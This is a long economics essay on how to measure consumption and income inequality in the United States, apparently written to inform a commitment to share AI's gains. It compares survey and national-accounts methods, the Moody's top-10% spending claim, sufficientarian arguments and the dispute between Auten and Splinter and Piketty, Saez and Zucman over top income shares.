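A legislature that had to name one kind of inequality in advance could make a decent case for consumption. The argument assumes that being rich or poor matters because it affects how well people live. A household's consumption reflects its living standard better than one year's income does, because people save in good years and borrow or spend their savings in bad ones. On this view, a commitment should try to make consumption more equal.

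### The argument from living standards

In *Consumption Inequality*, Attanasio and Pistaferri (2016) suggest that consumption may be a better gauge of changes in well-being than income, since people care mostly about their standard of living. But a standard of living includes more than goods and services. *The inequality that matters most* (2016), a short note from the American Economic Association, reports that the same essay found that high-income Americans also enjoy better leisure. A worker who loses a job to AI, and whose dividend fully replaces the lost salary, has the same consumption as before and perhaps forty more free hours a week. Whether the worker is better off depends a lot on whether they liked the job.

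Saving can make people's consumption more equal than their incomes. Suppose a freelance translator earns $100,000 one year and nothing the next, while a teacher earns $50,000 in both. Their incomes are very unequal in either year. But if the translator saves half of the first year's earnings for the second, both can consume $50,000 a year (ignoring tax), and most people would say they live equally well. Meyer and Sullivan (2017), in *Consumption and Income Inequality in the U.S. Since the 1960s*, add that consumption falls when a family's assets lose value or its debts force it to cut back, and income figures don't show either effect.

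The idea that consumption is the fair measure long predates consumption data. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that taxes should depend on what people consume, not on how rich they are. He compared someone who works hard, saves and consumes little with someone who idles and spends everything. Hobbes saw no reason to tax the saver more, since the state protects both equally.

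The economist Nicholas Kaldor turned this into a detailed proposal in *An Expenditure Tax* (1955). He thought people should be taxed on what they take out of the common pool rather than what they put into it. Rich people in Britain faced very high income tax rates, but they could live on untaxed capital gains or run down their fortunes. A tax on each person's yearly spending, with higher rates for bigger spenders, would reach them. Taxpayers would not need to keep receipts, because their spending could be calculated as the money they received during the year, including loans and the proceeds of selling assets, minus what they saved and invested. Because loans count, the tax would also reach an AI founder who borrows against shares to charter a yacht.

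Neither Hobbes nor Kaldor argued that consumption should be equal. Hobbes wanted people who consumed the same amount to pay the same tax, which allows enormous gaps in consumption. Kaldor wanted less inequality but did not rely on taxing consumption alone to get it. In the 1950s he advised India to tax both spending and wealth. India did so, but dropped the spending tax in the 1960s after it had raised very little.

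### How the United States measures consumption

Consumption is harder to observe than income because households don't report it to the tax office. The main American source is the Consumer Expenditure Survey, which the Census Bureau carries out for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It interviews about 20,000 households and collects spending diaries from about 11,000 (Horwich 2026, *Have U.S. consumers gone "K-shaped"?*). Interviewers ask a household about its last three months of spending, up to four times in a row, and concentrate on large or regular items such as rent and appliances. Households in the diary sample write down everything they buy for two weeks, which works better for groceries and other small purchases.

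The newest figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026), published in October. The Bureau had to reweight them because the 2025 government shutdown stopped the interviews for two months.

| Households by income | Average income before tax | Average spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest fifth | $18,125 | $37,935 |
| Second fifth | $46,080 | $51,405 |
| Middle fifth | $78,584 | $68,983 |
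| Fourth fifth | $126,349 | $92,250 |
| Highest fifth | $286,188 | $159,512 |

The highest fifth has nearly 16 times the income of the lowest but spends only about four times as much. Some of the difference fits the saving argument, because the lowest fifth includes retired people living on their savings. The lowest fifth also includes people who forgot to report some of their income.

Household spending can differ from consumption. The Bureau's published spending total counts what homeowners pay out, such as mortgage interest and property tax, so a retired couple who own their house outright appear to consume far less housing than a family renting an identical one. Meyer and Sullivan replace these payments with the rent that owners think their home would fetch. For cars, they ignore the purchase price and count a fixed fraction of the car's market value each year. They also exclude pension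 and Social Security contributions, which the Bureau includes in a category that makes up 12.4% of its total.

A bigger problem is that households report much less spending than the national accounts record. Aguiar and Bils (2013), in *Has Consumption Inequality Mirrored Income Inequality*, calculate that the survey captured 86% of the national total, excluding health care, in 1980–82 but only 66% in 2008–10. Horwich puts the share below 60% today. The gap varies widely between goods. Meyer and Sullivan report that the 2010 survey captured at least 95% of spending on rent and new vehicles, but 51% on restaurant meals, 32% on clothing and 22% on alcohol.

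### Did consumption inequality rise with income inequality?

Under-reporting would not affect comparisons between rich and poor if every household left out the same fraction of its spending, but Aguiar and Bils think richer households increasingly leave out more. From 1980 to 2010, the income gap between households in the 80th to 95th percentiles of income and those in the 5th to 20th grew by about 33%, while the gap in reported spending grew by only 11%. If both groups had under-reported equally, the poorer group's saving would have fallen from −23% of income to −59%, which does not match the saving those households reported in interviews.

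Aguiar and Bils estimated households' total spending from the mix of things they bought. As a household gets richer, it spends a larger share on luxuries and a smaller share on necessities, so the ratio between the two roughly indicates its total spending. The ratio stays the same even if the household reports only half its spending in every category. Between 1980–82 and 2008–10, the top income fifth raised its entertainment spending by 25% relative to groceries, which implies 18% more total spending. For the bottom fifth, the ratio fell by 40%, which implies 29% less. Comparing the two groups cancels any shared tendency to underreport entertainment more than groceries, and implies that the spending gap widened by 47%. These figures are differences in logarithms, which are close to percentages when changes are small. Using all 20 of their spending categories, they estimate that consumption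 inequality rose by a little over 30%, about as much as income inequality.

Meyer and Sullivan still measure total consumption but leave out the goods that people report badly. They add up groceries, rent and utilities, petrol, and the value of living in an owned home and driving an owned car. From the early 1960s to 2017, the ratio of the household at the 90th percentile to the one at the 10th rose by 25% for after-tax income and by 9.5% for consumption. After 2005, income inequality rose while consumption inequality fell.

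The method works if the well-reported goods take up the same share of the budget at every level of spending and their prices move in line with other prices. The evidence for the equal budget share is decent but imperfect. In one estimate, using 1988 data, a household that spends 10% more in total spends only 8.1% more on these goods, which would make the method understate rising inequality. But even if that held for the whole period, the estimated 9.5% rise in inequality would become only about 12%.

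They also reran Aguiar and Bils's method on different sets of goods, using data from the 2015 published version. For comparison, income inequality rose by 34% in this data.

| Goods in the calculation | Change in consumption inequality, 1980–82 to 2008–10 |
| --- | --- |
| Seven well-reported categories | −5.8% |
| Thirteen largest categories | +13.1% |
| Thirteen largest, plus domestic service, childcare and education | +35.3% |
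| All categories | +42.5% |

Domestic service, childcare and education account for 2.8% of spending, but including them nearly triples the estimated rise in consumption inequality. They fit the method badly because it uses the logarithm of spending, which is undefined at zero, and 60% of households report spending nothing on education. This is strong evidence that the larger estimates are fragile, but weaker evidence that the true rise was small, because nannies and private schools are where one would expect rich families to increase their spending faster than others, and a method that excludes these categories cannot detect that.

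Other researchers agree with Aguiar and Bils, using different data. In *The Evolution of Income, Consumption, and Leisure Inequality in the United States*, Attanasio, Hurst and Pistaferri compared the interview results with the diaries, the value of people's vehicles, spending on entertainment relative to food, and a separate long-running survey, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics. They concluded that consumption inequality had risen substantially. In *Consumption Inequality over the Last Half Century*, Attanasio and Pistaferri (2014) used the Panel Study to build a series from 1967 to 2010. The study asked about only a few kinds of spending before 1999, so they estimated the rest from later answers. Meyer and Sullivan object that this requires a starting year in which people reported everything properly, and that no such year exists. They also object to the diaries, because someone who switches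 from weekly shopping to one huge monthly trip will seem to spend far more or far less than usual in a two-week diary. They cite research that attributes most of the rise since 1980 in inequality measured by the diaries to changes of this kind.

On balance, the smaller rise looks more credible for the middle 80% of households. But neither estimate covers the people a benefit-sharing commitment is mostly about, because the data at the very top are poor. Aguiar and Bils stop at the 95th percentile, and Meyer and Sullivan stop at the 90th. Within that range, the two sides' findings for the upper half are closer than their headline numbers. Meyer and Sullivan find that the ratio between the 90th percentile and the median rose by 19% for income and 13% for consumption.

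More recent evidence is mixed. *K-shaped Economy or Not* (Routh and Shy, 2026) found from a payments survey that the top two income fifths increased their spending substantially faster than the other three between 2021 and 2025, both overall and on groceries and necessities. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a New York Fed publication, dates the divergence to 2023 and finds none before the pandemic. In an earlier New York Fed series included in Horwich's comparison, spending since 2020 rose 36% for high-income households and 29% for low-income ones, a small gap over five years.

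### Do the top 10% do half the spending?

The widely quoted claim that the top 10% of American earners account for about half of consumer spending comes from Moody's Analytics, an economic research firm. Fortune (2025) reported in February 2025 that the share had risen from just over a third some 35 years earlier. Bloomberg's *Top 10% of Earners Drive a Growing Share of US Consumer Spending* (2025) put it at 49.2% that September. People now use the figure in arguments about AI, including Graylin (2026), who cites it in *The AGI Windfall Mirage* as evidence that the gains from the AI boom are going to a small group of shareholders.

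Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's, estimates each income group's spending without observing it directly. He uses Federal Reserve data on what each group owns and on how much money flows into each kind of asset to estimate the group's saving, then subtracts that from its disposable income. Kaldor proposed the same subtraction for tax returns, but Zandi applies it to whole income groups, using estimates from several sources.

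Estimating consumption by subtracting saving from income magnifies errors in the income data. Household E in the five-household country has an income of 100 out of a total of 200, saves 44 and consumes 56, which is 37% of all consumption. If a statistician overlooked E's higher tax rate and put its income at 120, with total income unchanged, its estimated consumption would be 76, or 51% of the total. The ten-point error in E's income share would produce a larger error in its consumption share.

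Moody's made roughly this mistake. Hoham and Yang's Dallas Fed paper, *Consumption concentration may be up, adding slightly to economic fragility*, repeated the calculation but allowed for the higher taxes that high earners pay. Moody's adopted the correction, and a Bloomberg column on the dispute, carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026), gives the top tenth's revised share as 45.8% for 2025. Graylin's essay came out two months later and still uses the old figure. A commitment that began paying once the top tenth's share passed 47% would have paid out under the old method but not the new one, although nobody's spending had changed.

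The official survey puts the share at half that level.

| Estimate | Top 10% | Top 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moody's, before the tax correction | 49.2% (mid-2025) | |
| Moody's, after the correction | 45.8% (2025) | 60% (early 2026) |
| Hoham and Yang | | 57% (2020 to mid-2025) |
| Survey scaled up to the national accounts | 25.7% (2023) | |
| Consumer Expenditure Survey | 22.9% (2024) | 39% (2025) |

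One attempted compromise is to scale the survey up to the national accounts, a method that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Distribution of Personal Consumption Expenditures* describes as a prototype. The bureau's statisticians start with the interviews, add spending from similar households in the diary sample, and estimate items that other people pay for, such as employer health insurance. They raise the figures for the top 5% of spenders, who probably under-report, and then scale up each kind of spending to match the national total. The top tenth's share of spending was almost flat, at 26.3% in 2000 and 25.7% in 2023. Over roughly the same period, its share of income rose to a record, according to Equitable Growth's *U.S. income data for 2024*.

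The Moody's figure is almost certainly too high. Antoine Levy, a Berkeley economist cited by Advisor Perspectives, notes that the top tenth receives only about 30% to 37% of income after taxes and transfers, and that high earners save a larger share of their income. Their share of spending should therefore be even lower. This argument is not conclusive, because disposable income leaves out capital gains, and rich households can spend more than their income by selling shares or borrowing against them. Zandi relies on this effect, but it would have to be very large to produce the Moody's figure. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Distribution of Personal Income* puts the top fifth's share of pre-tax income at 52.8% in 2024, and for that group to do 60% of the spending, it would have to save less of its income than everyone else.

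The survey almost certainly understates the top tenth's share of consumption. Hoham and Yang find that the top fifth has only 47% of the income in the survey's sample, compared with 60% in a Federal Reserve survey that makes a special effort to include the wealthy. America's roughly 1,100 billionaires hardly appear in the first survey. Some very wealthy people also have modest incomes, as Horwich notes, so ranking households by income can place heavy spenders outside the top group. A reasonable guess is that the top tenth accounts for between a quarter and a third of consumption.

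Zandi told Bloomberg that he wouldn't "die on the hill" of the 45% level, but would fight for the claim that the share has risen steadily for more than 30 years. Hoham and Yang's version of his method gives that claim only modest support, with the top fifth's share of spending rising from 53% in the 1990s to 57% in the 2020s, while its share of wealth rose from 61% to 71%. *The richest 20% are the only ones powering the U.S. economy* (Pringle, 2026) reports the most recent Moody's update, in which the top fifth's spending rose 4% after inflation in a year and everyone else's was unchanged. If AI stocks are behind that difference, a crash could reverse it without making any poor household better off.

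### Where consumption and living standards come apart

Suppose an AI founder owns $20 billion of shares, lives in an ordinary house and spends $150,000 a year. Measured by consumption, the founder is slightly worse off than the average household in the top fifth. Hobbes would have found this reasonable, since the founder has taken little from the common pool and the $20 billion is invested in data centres. But most people would rather be the founder than a dentist who spends the same amount, because the founder can stop working tomorrow, never has to fear a medical bill, and could at any time spend far more or buy political influence, which barely registers as consumption.

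Frugality at the top also means there is little consumption there to redistribute. If a thousand such founders stopped spending entirely, that would free $150 million, or about 45 cents per American. Any large increase in poor people's consumption has to come from money the founders would have invested, or from the extra output that AI makes possible. If Anthropic's co-founders give away 80% of their holdings, as they have pledged, their own consumption need not change, so a consumption measure would reflect only how the recipients used the money.

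At the bottom of the distribution, free public services make consumption hard to measure. The main survey records only what households pay themselves, so recorded spending can fall when a family becomes better off. If a public fund gave a family free health insurance worth $6,000, and the family saved the $2,000 it used to pay for insurance, its recorded spending would fall by $2,000. The scaled-up version does better, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics credits each person on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, with the average cost of covering someone. But it follows the national accounts in leaving out care in government-owned facilities. A fund would therefore reduce measured consumption inequality if it paid private hospitals to treat the poor, but not if it built its own public clinics to treat them.

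AI services may be the hardest consumption to count. A student who uses a free chatbot as a maths tutor receives a service that used to be expensive, but a spending survey records zero. Graylin argues that much of the gain from AI will reach people through free or much cheaper products, and cites research that values improvements in smartphone cameras alone at 0.63 percentage points of welfare growth a year, none of it in GDP. Counting AI services could change measured inequality a lot. If every household in the five-household country received AI services worth 10, and statisticians counted them, the consumption Gini would fall from 0.29 to 0.22.

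The Bureau already counts the value of free bank accounts, which is a precedent for counting other free services. It spreads that value across households mainly in proportion to their balances, so the rich get most of it. A similar rule for AI might assign the value of chatbots to whoever uses them most or to whoever owns the most computers, and the two would give different results. Cheaper AI would also undermine Meyer and Sullivan's method, which assumes that the prices of food, housing, fuel and cars keep pace with other prices. If legal advice and software become nearly free while rents keep rising, that assumption fails, and poor families gain less from the lower prices because they spend more of their budgets on rent.

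Current spending can also hide insecurity. Two households may each consume $45,000 a year even though one has $150,000 in the bank and the other has nothing. Abbott and Gallipoli (2022) warn that consumption in any one year also reflects how easily people can borrow, how old they are and what risks they face. Researchers can account for some of this. *Distributional Decomposition of Consumption Inequality Change During COVID-19* (2026), for example, includes each household's assets to measure its ability to keep spending when its income drops, but the result is then partly a measure of wealth.

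Consumption data have the advantage of indicating whether people expect a loss of income to last. According to research that Meyer and Sullivan cite, households mostly maintain their spending through temporary losses of income but cut it after permanent ones. If laid-off programmers expected to find similar work within months, their spending would hardly change, while a sharp cut would suggest that they thought their occupation was finished. Consumption is therefore useful for judging how much harm AI has done, but much less useful as an early warning, since a programmer with a year's savings who expected to find work could be unemployed for most of that year before the figures changed.

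Many of the poorest households have few resources to cover losses. Meyer and Sullivan found that 71% of the lowest-income fifth had no credit card debt in 2016 and that the average balance was $624. They conclude that borrowing and saving explain little of the gap between income and consumption at the bottom, and that under-reported income, especially government benefits, probably explains much of it. The textbook reason for preferring consumption is that people save and borrow, but for the poor the better reason may be that they remember their rent more accurately than their benefits.

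### Whether a floor is enough

Someone could accept that consumption is what matters and still deny that it should be equal. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that what matters morally is whether each person has enough. He saw nothing wrong with some people having far more than others, as long as everyone has enough. On this view, known as sufficientarianism, people who say they object to inequality are usually objecting to poverty.

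In one of Frankfurt's examples, ten people have 40 units of medicine, and each needs five units to survive. Equal shares give everyone four units, and all ten die. Giving five units each to eight people saves eight. Scarcity of this kind is rare in rich countries, but the example shows that equal shares can be useless or harmful when they leave people below a threshold.

This view favors directing a windfall clause's payments to the poorest people. If the $488 billion in O'Keefe and colleagues' example went only to the poorest billion, each would get $488 instead of $49. That is about $1.30 a day, a very large raise for someone living on two or three dollars a day. This plan is better, and seeing that doesn't require measuring what the top 10% spend. But the case for it does not depend on Frankfurt, since a dollar does more good for a poor person than for a rich one whether or not there is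 a threshold.

The difference shows up once everyone has reached the floor. Suppose the five-household country, where consumption runs from 10 for A to 56 for E, receives a windfall of 30 and decides that 20 is enough. Raising A to 20 takes 10 of the windfall. Frankfurt's view gives no reason to prefer sharing the other 20 between B and C to giving it all to E. Paula Casal made this objection in general form in *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007). She argued that the urgency of lifting people above a threshold is much easier to accept than the claim that distribution doesn't matter after that. This objection would matter most if AI made a country so rich that meeting the floor took only a small part of the gains.

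It is also hard to set the floor without looking at what other people have. Adam Smith observed in *The Wealth of Nations* that a labourer in eighteenth-century England would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, though the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. Home internet has become a necessity in the same way within a generation, and access to a capable AI system may follow. A floor that rises as others get richer depends partly on inequality, even if its defenders would not describe it that way.

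Still, officials can check a consumption floor more easily than consumption equality. For a floor, they need good data on households with little to spend, and the survey does fairly well at recording what those households mostly buy, which is food, rent and utilities. To check whether AI shareholders' consumption has pulled away from everyone else's, they would need figures for the top 1%, which the survey cannot reliably supply.

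## Income inequality

For the top 1%, income data are much better than consumption data, because rich people have to file tax returns. In the US, researchers can trace top incomes back more than a century, but they still disagree about whether the top 1%'s share of after-tax income has risen by three-quarters since 1979 or by less than a fifth. Nearly all of the disagreement is about income that never appears on a personal tax return, which makes up about 40% of national income.

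### What counts as income

*Measuring Income and Income Inequality* (Clarke and Kopczuk, 2025) lists sixteen concepts of income. It also mentions a survey of Mormons, who give part of their income to their church. Their idea of "income" matched neither the definition used in tax law nor the one used in economics.

Three income concepts matter most here: market income, disposable income (income after taxes and transfers) and pre-tax national income. To measure pre-tax national income, researchers allocate all of a country's national income (its output minus depreciation, plus net income from abroad) among its residents. For each concept, they must decide how to treat health insurance, transfers, retained profits and capital gains.

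Employers' health insurance payments are untaxed in the United States, but they are part of workers' pay, so they belong in national income. If a hospital pays a cleaner $30,000 and spends $15,000 on insurance for the cleaner's family, the insurance raises the cleaner's pre-tax income by 50%, to $45,000. The same policy adds only 3% to the income of a surgeon paid $500,000. Auten and Splinter (2024), in *Income Inequality in the United States*, find that counting employers' benefits lowers the top 1%'s share of income in 2019 by 0.9 percentage points.

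Government transfers grew from 5% of US national income in 1960 to 16% in 2019. National income excludes them because they only move money between people, but without them many retired people seem to have almost no income. When Auten and Splinter add transfers, the top 1%'s share in 2019 drops from 13.8% to 12.0%. They value public health insurance at what it costs the government, which was $820 billion for Medicare (mostly for the elderly) and $670 billion for Medicaid. So if AI made the same treatments 30% cheaper, recipients' measured income would fall by about $450 billion and inequality would seem to rise, although nobody was getting worse care.

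Retained profits are profits that a company keeps instead of paying out as dividends. They are part of national income, so researchers have to assign them to shareholders, but shareholders do not report them on their tax returns. Capital gains are not part of national income, even when the owner sells, because a higher price for an existing asset is not output. Clarke and Kopczuk note that adding realised gains could count some money twice, since retained profits are already in the total and tend to raise share prices.

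How rich an AI founder appears to be depends on how a measure treats these last two items. Suppose a founder owns 10% of a company whose value rises from $10 billion to $20 billion in a year. The founder takes a salary of $100,000 and sells no shares. The company makes $200 million after tax, reinvests all of it and pays no dividend.

| Concept | The founder's income for the year |
| --- | --- |
| Market income | $100,000 |
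| Pre-tax national income, ignoring company taxes | $20.1 million |
| Haig–Simons income (consumption plus the change in wealth) | $1,000.1 million |

The founder is a billion dollars richer but reports about $100,000 of income to the tax office. The founder can borrow against the shares to buy a house, and a loan is not income under any of these definitions. If the company had lost $200 million, the founder's pre-tax national income would have been about minus $20 million, near the bottom of the distribution.

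Researchers can arrive at even the $20.1 million only if they know who owns the company. The United States has no register that links all companies to their owners, so Auten and Splinter assign retained profits on directly held shares mostly in proportion to the dividends that people report. This method assigns almost nothing to a founder whose company pays no dividend. Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2026) give an example in *Income Inequality in the United States*, a comment on Auten and Splinter's article of the same name. In 2019, Jeff Bezos, Sergey Brin, Warren Buffett, Larry Page and Mark Zuckerberg together had about $16 billion in pre-tax profits through their shares, and Auten and Splinter's method assigns them a negligible part of it.

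### Surveys, tax returns and national accounts

The three main sources of income data each have a different weakness. Household surveys reach people who do not file tax returns, but they miss some kinds of income and people under-report others. The Census Bureau's survey captured about 64% of national income in 2019, according to Auten and Splinter, and the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances captured about 70%.

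Tax returns measure top incomes better. Auten and Splinter's data for 2019 include all 33,700 returns with more than $8.5 million of income. But the income reported on tax returns changes when tax law changes. Until 1986 the top rate of personal income tax was higher than the rate on companies, so owners could save tax by keeping profits inside a company. The Tax Reform Act of that year cut the top personal rate from 50% to 28%, below the company rate of 34%. Many owners then turned their firms into "pass-through" businesses, whose profits go straight onto the owners' personal returns. The top 1%'s share of income on tax returns rose from 9% in 1962 to 19% in 2019. A third of the rise came in the years just before and after the reform, partly because profits that had previously stayed inside companies now appeared on personal returns.

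Marriage also affects the measured top share, because a married couple usually files one return. Between 1960 and 2019, the share of returns filed by married couples fell from 67% to 37%, but in the top 1% it fell only from 90% to 85%. There are now more returns per person, so the top 1% of returns covers well over 1% of the population. When Auten and Splinter count people instead of returns, the top 1% share in 2019 falls by 2.9 percentage points, though ranking families by income adjusted for family size then adds back 1.3 points.

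To build distributional national accounts, researchers start with tax returns and add each missing kind of income, distributing it by whatever rule seems best, until the total equals national income. Clarke and Kopczuk, who do not take sides in the American dispute, describe a trade-off in which tax returns give information about actual individuals but cover a shrinking part of the economy, while the broader measures cover everything but depend on contestable assumptions about who gets what.

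### The dispute over the top 1%

Piketty, Saez and Zucman published their distributional accounts for the United States in 2018. Gerald Auten, then at the US Treasury, and David Splinter, of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, used the same approach with different rules. These are their estimates of the top 1%'s share, with the 1979 figures for Piketty and colleagues worked out from the gaps they report:

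| | Auten and Splinter, 1979 | Auten and Splinter, 2019 | Piketty and colleagues, 1979 | Piketty and colleagues, 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-tax income | 9.4% | 13.8% | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| After-tax income | 7.4% | 8.8% | 8.5% | 15.1% |

They agree that the top 1% receives a much larger share of the income on tax returns than it used to. In 2019 this income was 58% of national income, and 17.2% of it went to the top 1%. Piketty and colleagues use a simple formula for what happens when a researcher adds a further amount $S$ to an observed total $Y$:

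$$\text{new top share} = \text{old top share} \times \frac{Y}{Y+S} + s \times \frac{S}{Y+S}$$

Here $s$ is the share of the added income that goes to the top 1% after the researcher re-ranks everyone by their new totals. With $Y$ at 58 and $S$ at 42, a final share of 19.0% requires $s$ to be about 21%, and a final share of 13.8% requires about 9%. The whole pre-tax dispute for 2019 is therefore about whether the richest 1% gets roughly a fifth or a tenth of the income that personal tax returns leave out.

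For years both sides argued mostly about unreported income, which people hide from the tax office. In *David Splinter responds to Saez and Zucman* (2020), a reply carried by Marginal Revolution, Splinter called it "the most consequential difference". National income includes an official estimate of total unreported income, and researchers have to decide who received it. Piketty and colleagues assigned it mainly to people who report business profits, in proportion to those profits, which put about half of unreported business income in the top 1%.

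Auten and Splinter object that this ignores what auditors find. Suppose a builder earns $300,000 but reports a loss of $5,000. Reported income puts the builder at the bottom of the distribution, and a rule that allocates hidden income by reported profits gives the builder none. Random audits by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) find many such people, and Auten and Splinter conclude that only about 15% of the hidden business income should go to the top 1%. In their article, this choice explains 2.0 points of the 6.0-point gap between the two pre-tax estimates for 2014, more than any other choice. The two methods differ by 35 percentage points in how much of the $0.8 trillion they assign to the top 1%, and that difference equals nearly 2% of that year's $15.2 trillion national income.

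The builder is a good argument against the older rule, but random audits also miss sophisticated evasion through offshore accounts and pass-through businesses. Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, using cases where special enforcement had exposed the evasion. Auten and Splinter's figure for the top 1% is therefore probably too low. According to their abstract in The Unassuming Economist's *Misreported Income and the Dynamics of Income Inequality*, John Iselin and Daniel Reck estimate that, at plausible rates of hiding, adding hidden income should increase the rise in the top 1%'s pre-tax share from 1962 to 2019 by 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points. Piketty and colleagues' method adds 0.6 points and Auten and Splinter's subtracts 0.3. When Iselin and Reck start from the narrower income on tax returns, the plausible range is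 −0.1 to 0.8, and both teams fall outside it, Piketty and colleagues at 1.0 and Auten and Splinter at −0.7.

In December 2023, Piketty, Saez and Zucman argued in *Comment on Auten and Splinter (2023)* that Auten and Splinter could only get a flat trend by assuming that unobserved income had become far more equal. Splinter replied within a day or so in Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023). He argued that income outside tax returns really had shifted away from the top, because retained company profits had shrunk and untaxed health insurance had grown. In July 2024, in the first version of a new comment, Piketty and colleagues identified what they called an error in how Auten and Splinter treated partnerships. They set out the case in full in the August 2026 version.

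A partnership is a pass-through business that often owns expensive assets such as buildings, pipelines or sports teams. Tax law lets it write these off much faster than they wear out. A pipeline lasts about 40 years, for example, but its owners can deduct the cost over 15, or sometimes in the first year. Steve Ballmer, the former head of Microsoft, bought the Los Angeles Clippers basketball team for $2 billion in 2014 and over the next few years reported about $700 million of losses from writing it off. These write-offs legally exempt real profits from tax. Across all partnerships, the untaxed profit came to $411 billion in 2019, or 2.2% of national income, up from almost nothing in 1980.

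Auten and Splinter allocate this untaxed profit in proportion to the depreciation that people claim on their personal returns. But partnerships mostly claim depreciation on their own returns, so 78% of the profit goes to sole proprietors, such as ride-share drivers and small shopkeepers. In official figures, sole proprietors' total untaxed profit of this kind is minus $44 billion. Auten and Splinter's method places about 11% of the untaxed profit in the top 1%, compared with 65% when Piketty and colleagues assign it to the owners of partnerships.

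| Kind of income | Size in 2019 (% of national income) | Part going to the top 1%: Auten and Splinter | Part going to the top 1%: Piketty and colleagues | Points of the gap in the 1979–2019 rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untaxed partnership profit | 2.2 | 11% | 65% | 1.1 |
| Untaxed profit of S corporations, another pass-through form | 1.7 | 28% | 56% | 0.5 |
| Sales taxes, excises and tariffs | 6.6 | 7% | 19% | 0.5 |
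| Retained company profits | 3.1 | 28% | 33% | 0.4 |
| Income inside retirement accounts | 6.7 | 6% | 10% | 0.3 |
| Tax evasion | 4.6 | 11% | 28% | 0.2 |
| Everything else | 17.3 | 5% | 14% | 1.0 |

(The rounded points add up to slightly more than the total gap of 3.8.) Evasion has a large effect on the level of the top share, but the effect was about the same in 1979 as in 2019, so it explains only 5% of the disagreement about the trend. Untaxed pass-through profit explains 41%. Auten and Splinter's larger figure for "underreported income" combined the two. Equitable Growth's *New research doesn’t overturn consensus on rising U.S. income inequality*, which also sides with Piketty and colleagues, names underreported income as the largest discrepancy, as Auten and Splinter do.

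Piketty and colleagues are very probably right about partnerships. They tried several other assumptions about who owns them, including one that gave 30% of the money to pension funds and other widely held wealth, and the top 1% still received between 55% and 72%. *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?* (Balkir, Saez and colleagues, 2025) also provides some direct evidence by matching the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans to their tax returns. These people report large partnership losses for tax purposes, while the partnerships' own accounts show profits of similar size.

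Their argument about S corporations is good, but the amount is less certain because the Bureau of Economic Analysis has lowered its estimate of the untaxed profit from 1.7% to 1.0% of national income.

Other choices are harder to settle. Splinter makes a fair point that when interest rates fall, the rich's share of assets can grow faster than their share of the income from those assets. Piketty and colleagues accept their critics' removal of taxpayers who live abroad, and they have corrected a mistake about retirement accounts that Auten and Splinter had pointed out. Changing only the two pass-through items in Auten and Splinter's estimates puts the top 1%'s pre-tax income share in 2019 at 15.5% and its rise since 1979 at 6.0 percentage points instead of 4.4. That is a cautious estimate, and the true rise is probably between 6.0 points and Piketty and colleagues' 8.2.

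The sides also disagree about how to define after-tax income. Governments spend about 16% of national income on services such as schools, defence, police and roads. Auten and Splinter allocate half of this equally, which added $4,500 to each American's income in 2019, and the other half in proportion to income. Piketty and colleagues allocate all of it in proportion to income, so it has no effect on inequality. The choice changes the top 1%'s share by 1.5 points, and the data cannot settle it because nobody knows how much each person benefits from spending such as defence. A public fund that paid for schools would therefore reduce measured inequality under Auten and Splinter's method but not under Piketty and colleagues'.

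The argument continues over capital gains, which both teams leave out of their main series. Angry Bear's *Inequality Researcher David Splinter Really Doesn’t Like (or Understand) Haig-Simons Income* (2025), a blog post hostile to Splinter, reports that he has written a comment against an IRS working paper on who receives those gains.

### What happens as the capital share rises

AI could affect income inequality mainly by changing how unequal wages are and by shifting income from wages to the owners of capital. The second effect depends on how concentrated ownership of capital is.

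Let $\pi$ be the capital share. For each household $i$, let $w_i$ be its wages divided by the average household's wages, and $k_i$ its capital income divided by the average capital income. Without taxes or transfers, the household's income relative to the average is

$$y_i = \pi k_i + (1-\pi) w_i$$

The variance of $y$ measures how far households are from the average, and it splits into three parts:

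$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \pi^2\,\mathrm{Var}(k) + (1-\pi)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(w) + 2\pi(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{Cov}(k,w)$$

Income inequality can be split into inequality of capital income, inequality of wages, and the tendency of well-paid people to own more capital. This simplifies the decomposition in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), which also includes taxes, transfers, foreign ownership, and AI as a separate source of income.

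In the five-household country, suppose wealth earns 5% a year. Then 50 of the 200 in total income comes from capital, so the capital share is 25%, and the rest is wages. The variance of capital income is 2.32, that of wages is 0.32, and the covariance is 0.81. The formula gives 0.145 + 0.178 + 0.302 = 0.625. Now keep each household's share of the wages and of the capital fixed, and raise only the capital share:

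| Capital share | Variance of income | Income Gini | Household E's share of income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 0.63 | 0.40 | 50% |
| 50% | 1.06 | 0.50 | 60% |
| 75% | 1.63 | 0.60 | 70% |
| 100% | 2.32 | 0.70 | 80% |

As $\pi$ approaches 1, the terms with $(1-\pi)$ vanish and income inequality approaches the inequality of capital ownership. In the last row, the income Gini and E's share of income equal the country's wealth Gini and E's share of its wealth. This happens because wages become a smaller part of total income. Nobody in the table got richer relative to other owners or cheated anyone.

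Growiec and colleagues assume, as the table does, that inequality within each kind of income stays constant. They expect the ownership of AI to be even more concentrated than that of other capital, so the actual end point could be more unequal. Their treatment of foreign ownership also shows a limit of national figures. If all the AI profits earned in a country go abroad, they don't increase inequality among its residents, however far those residents fall behind the rest of the world.

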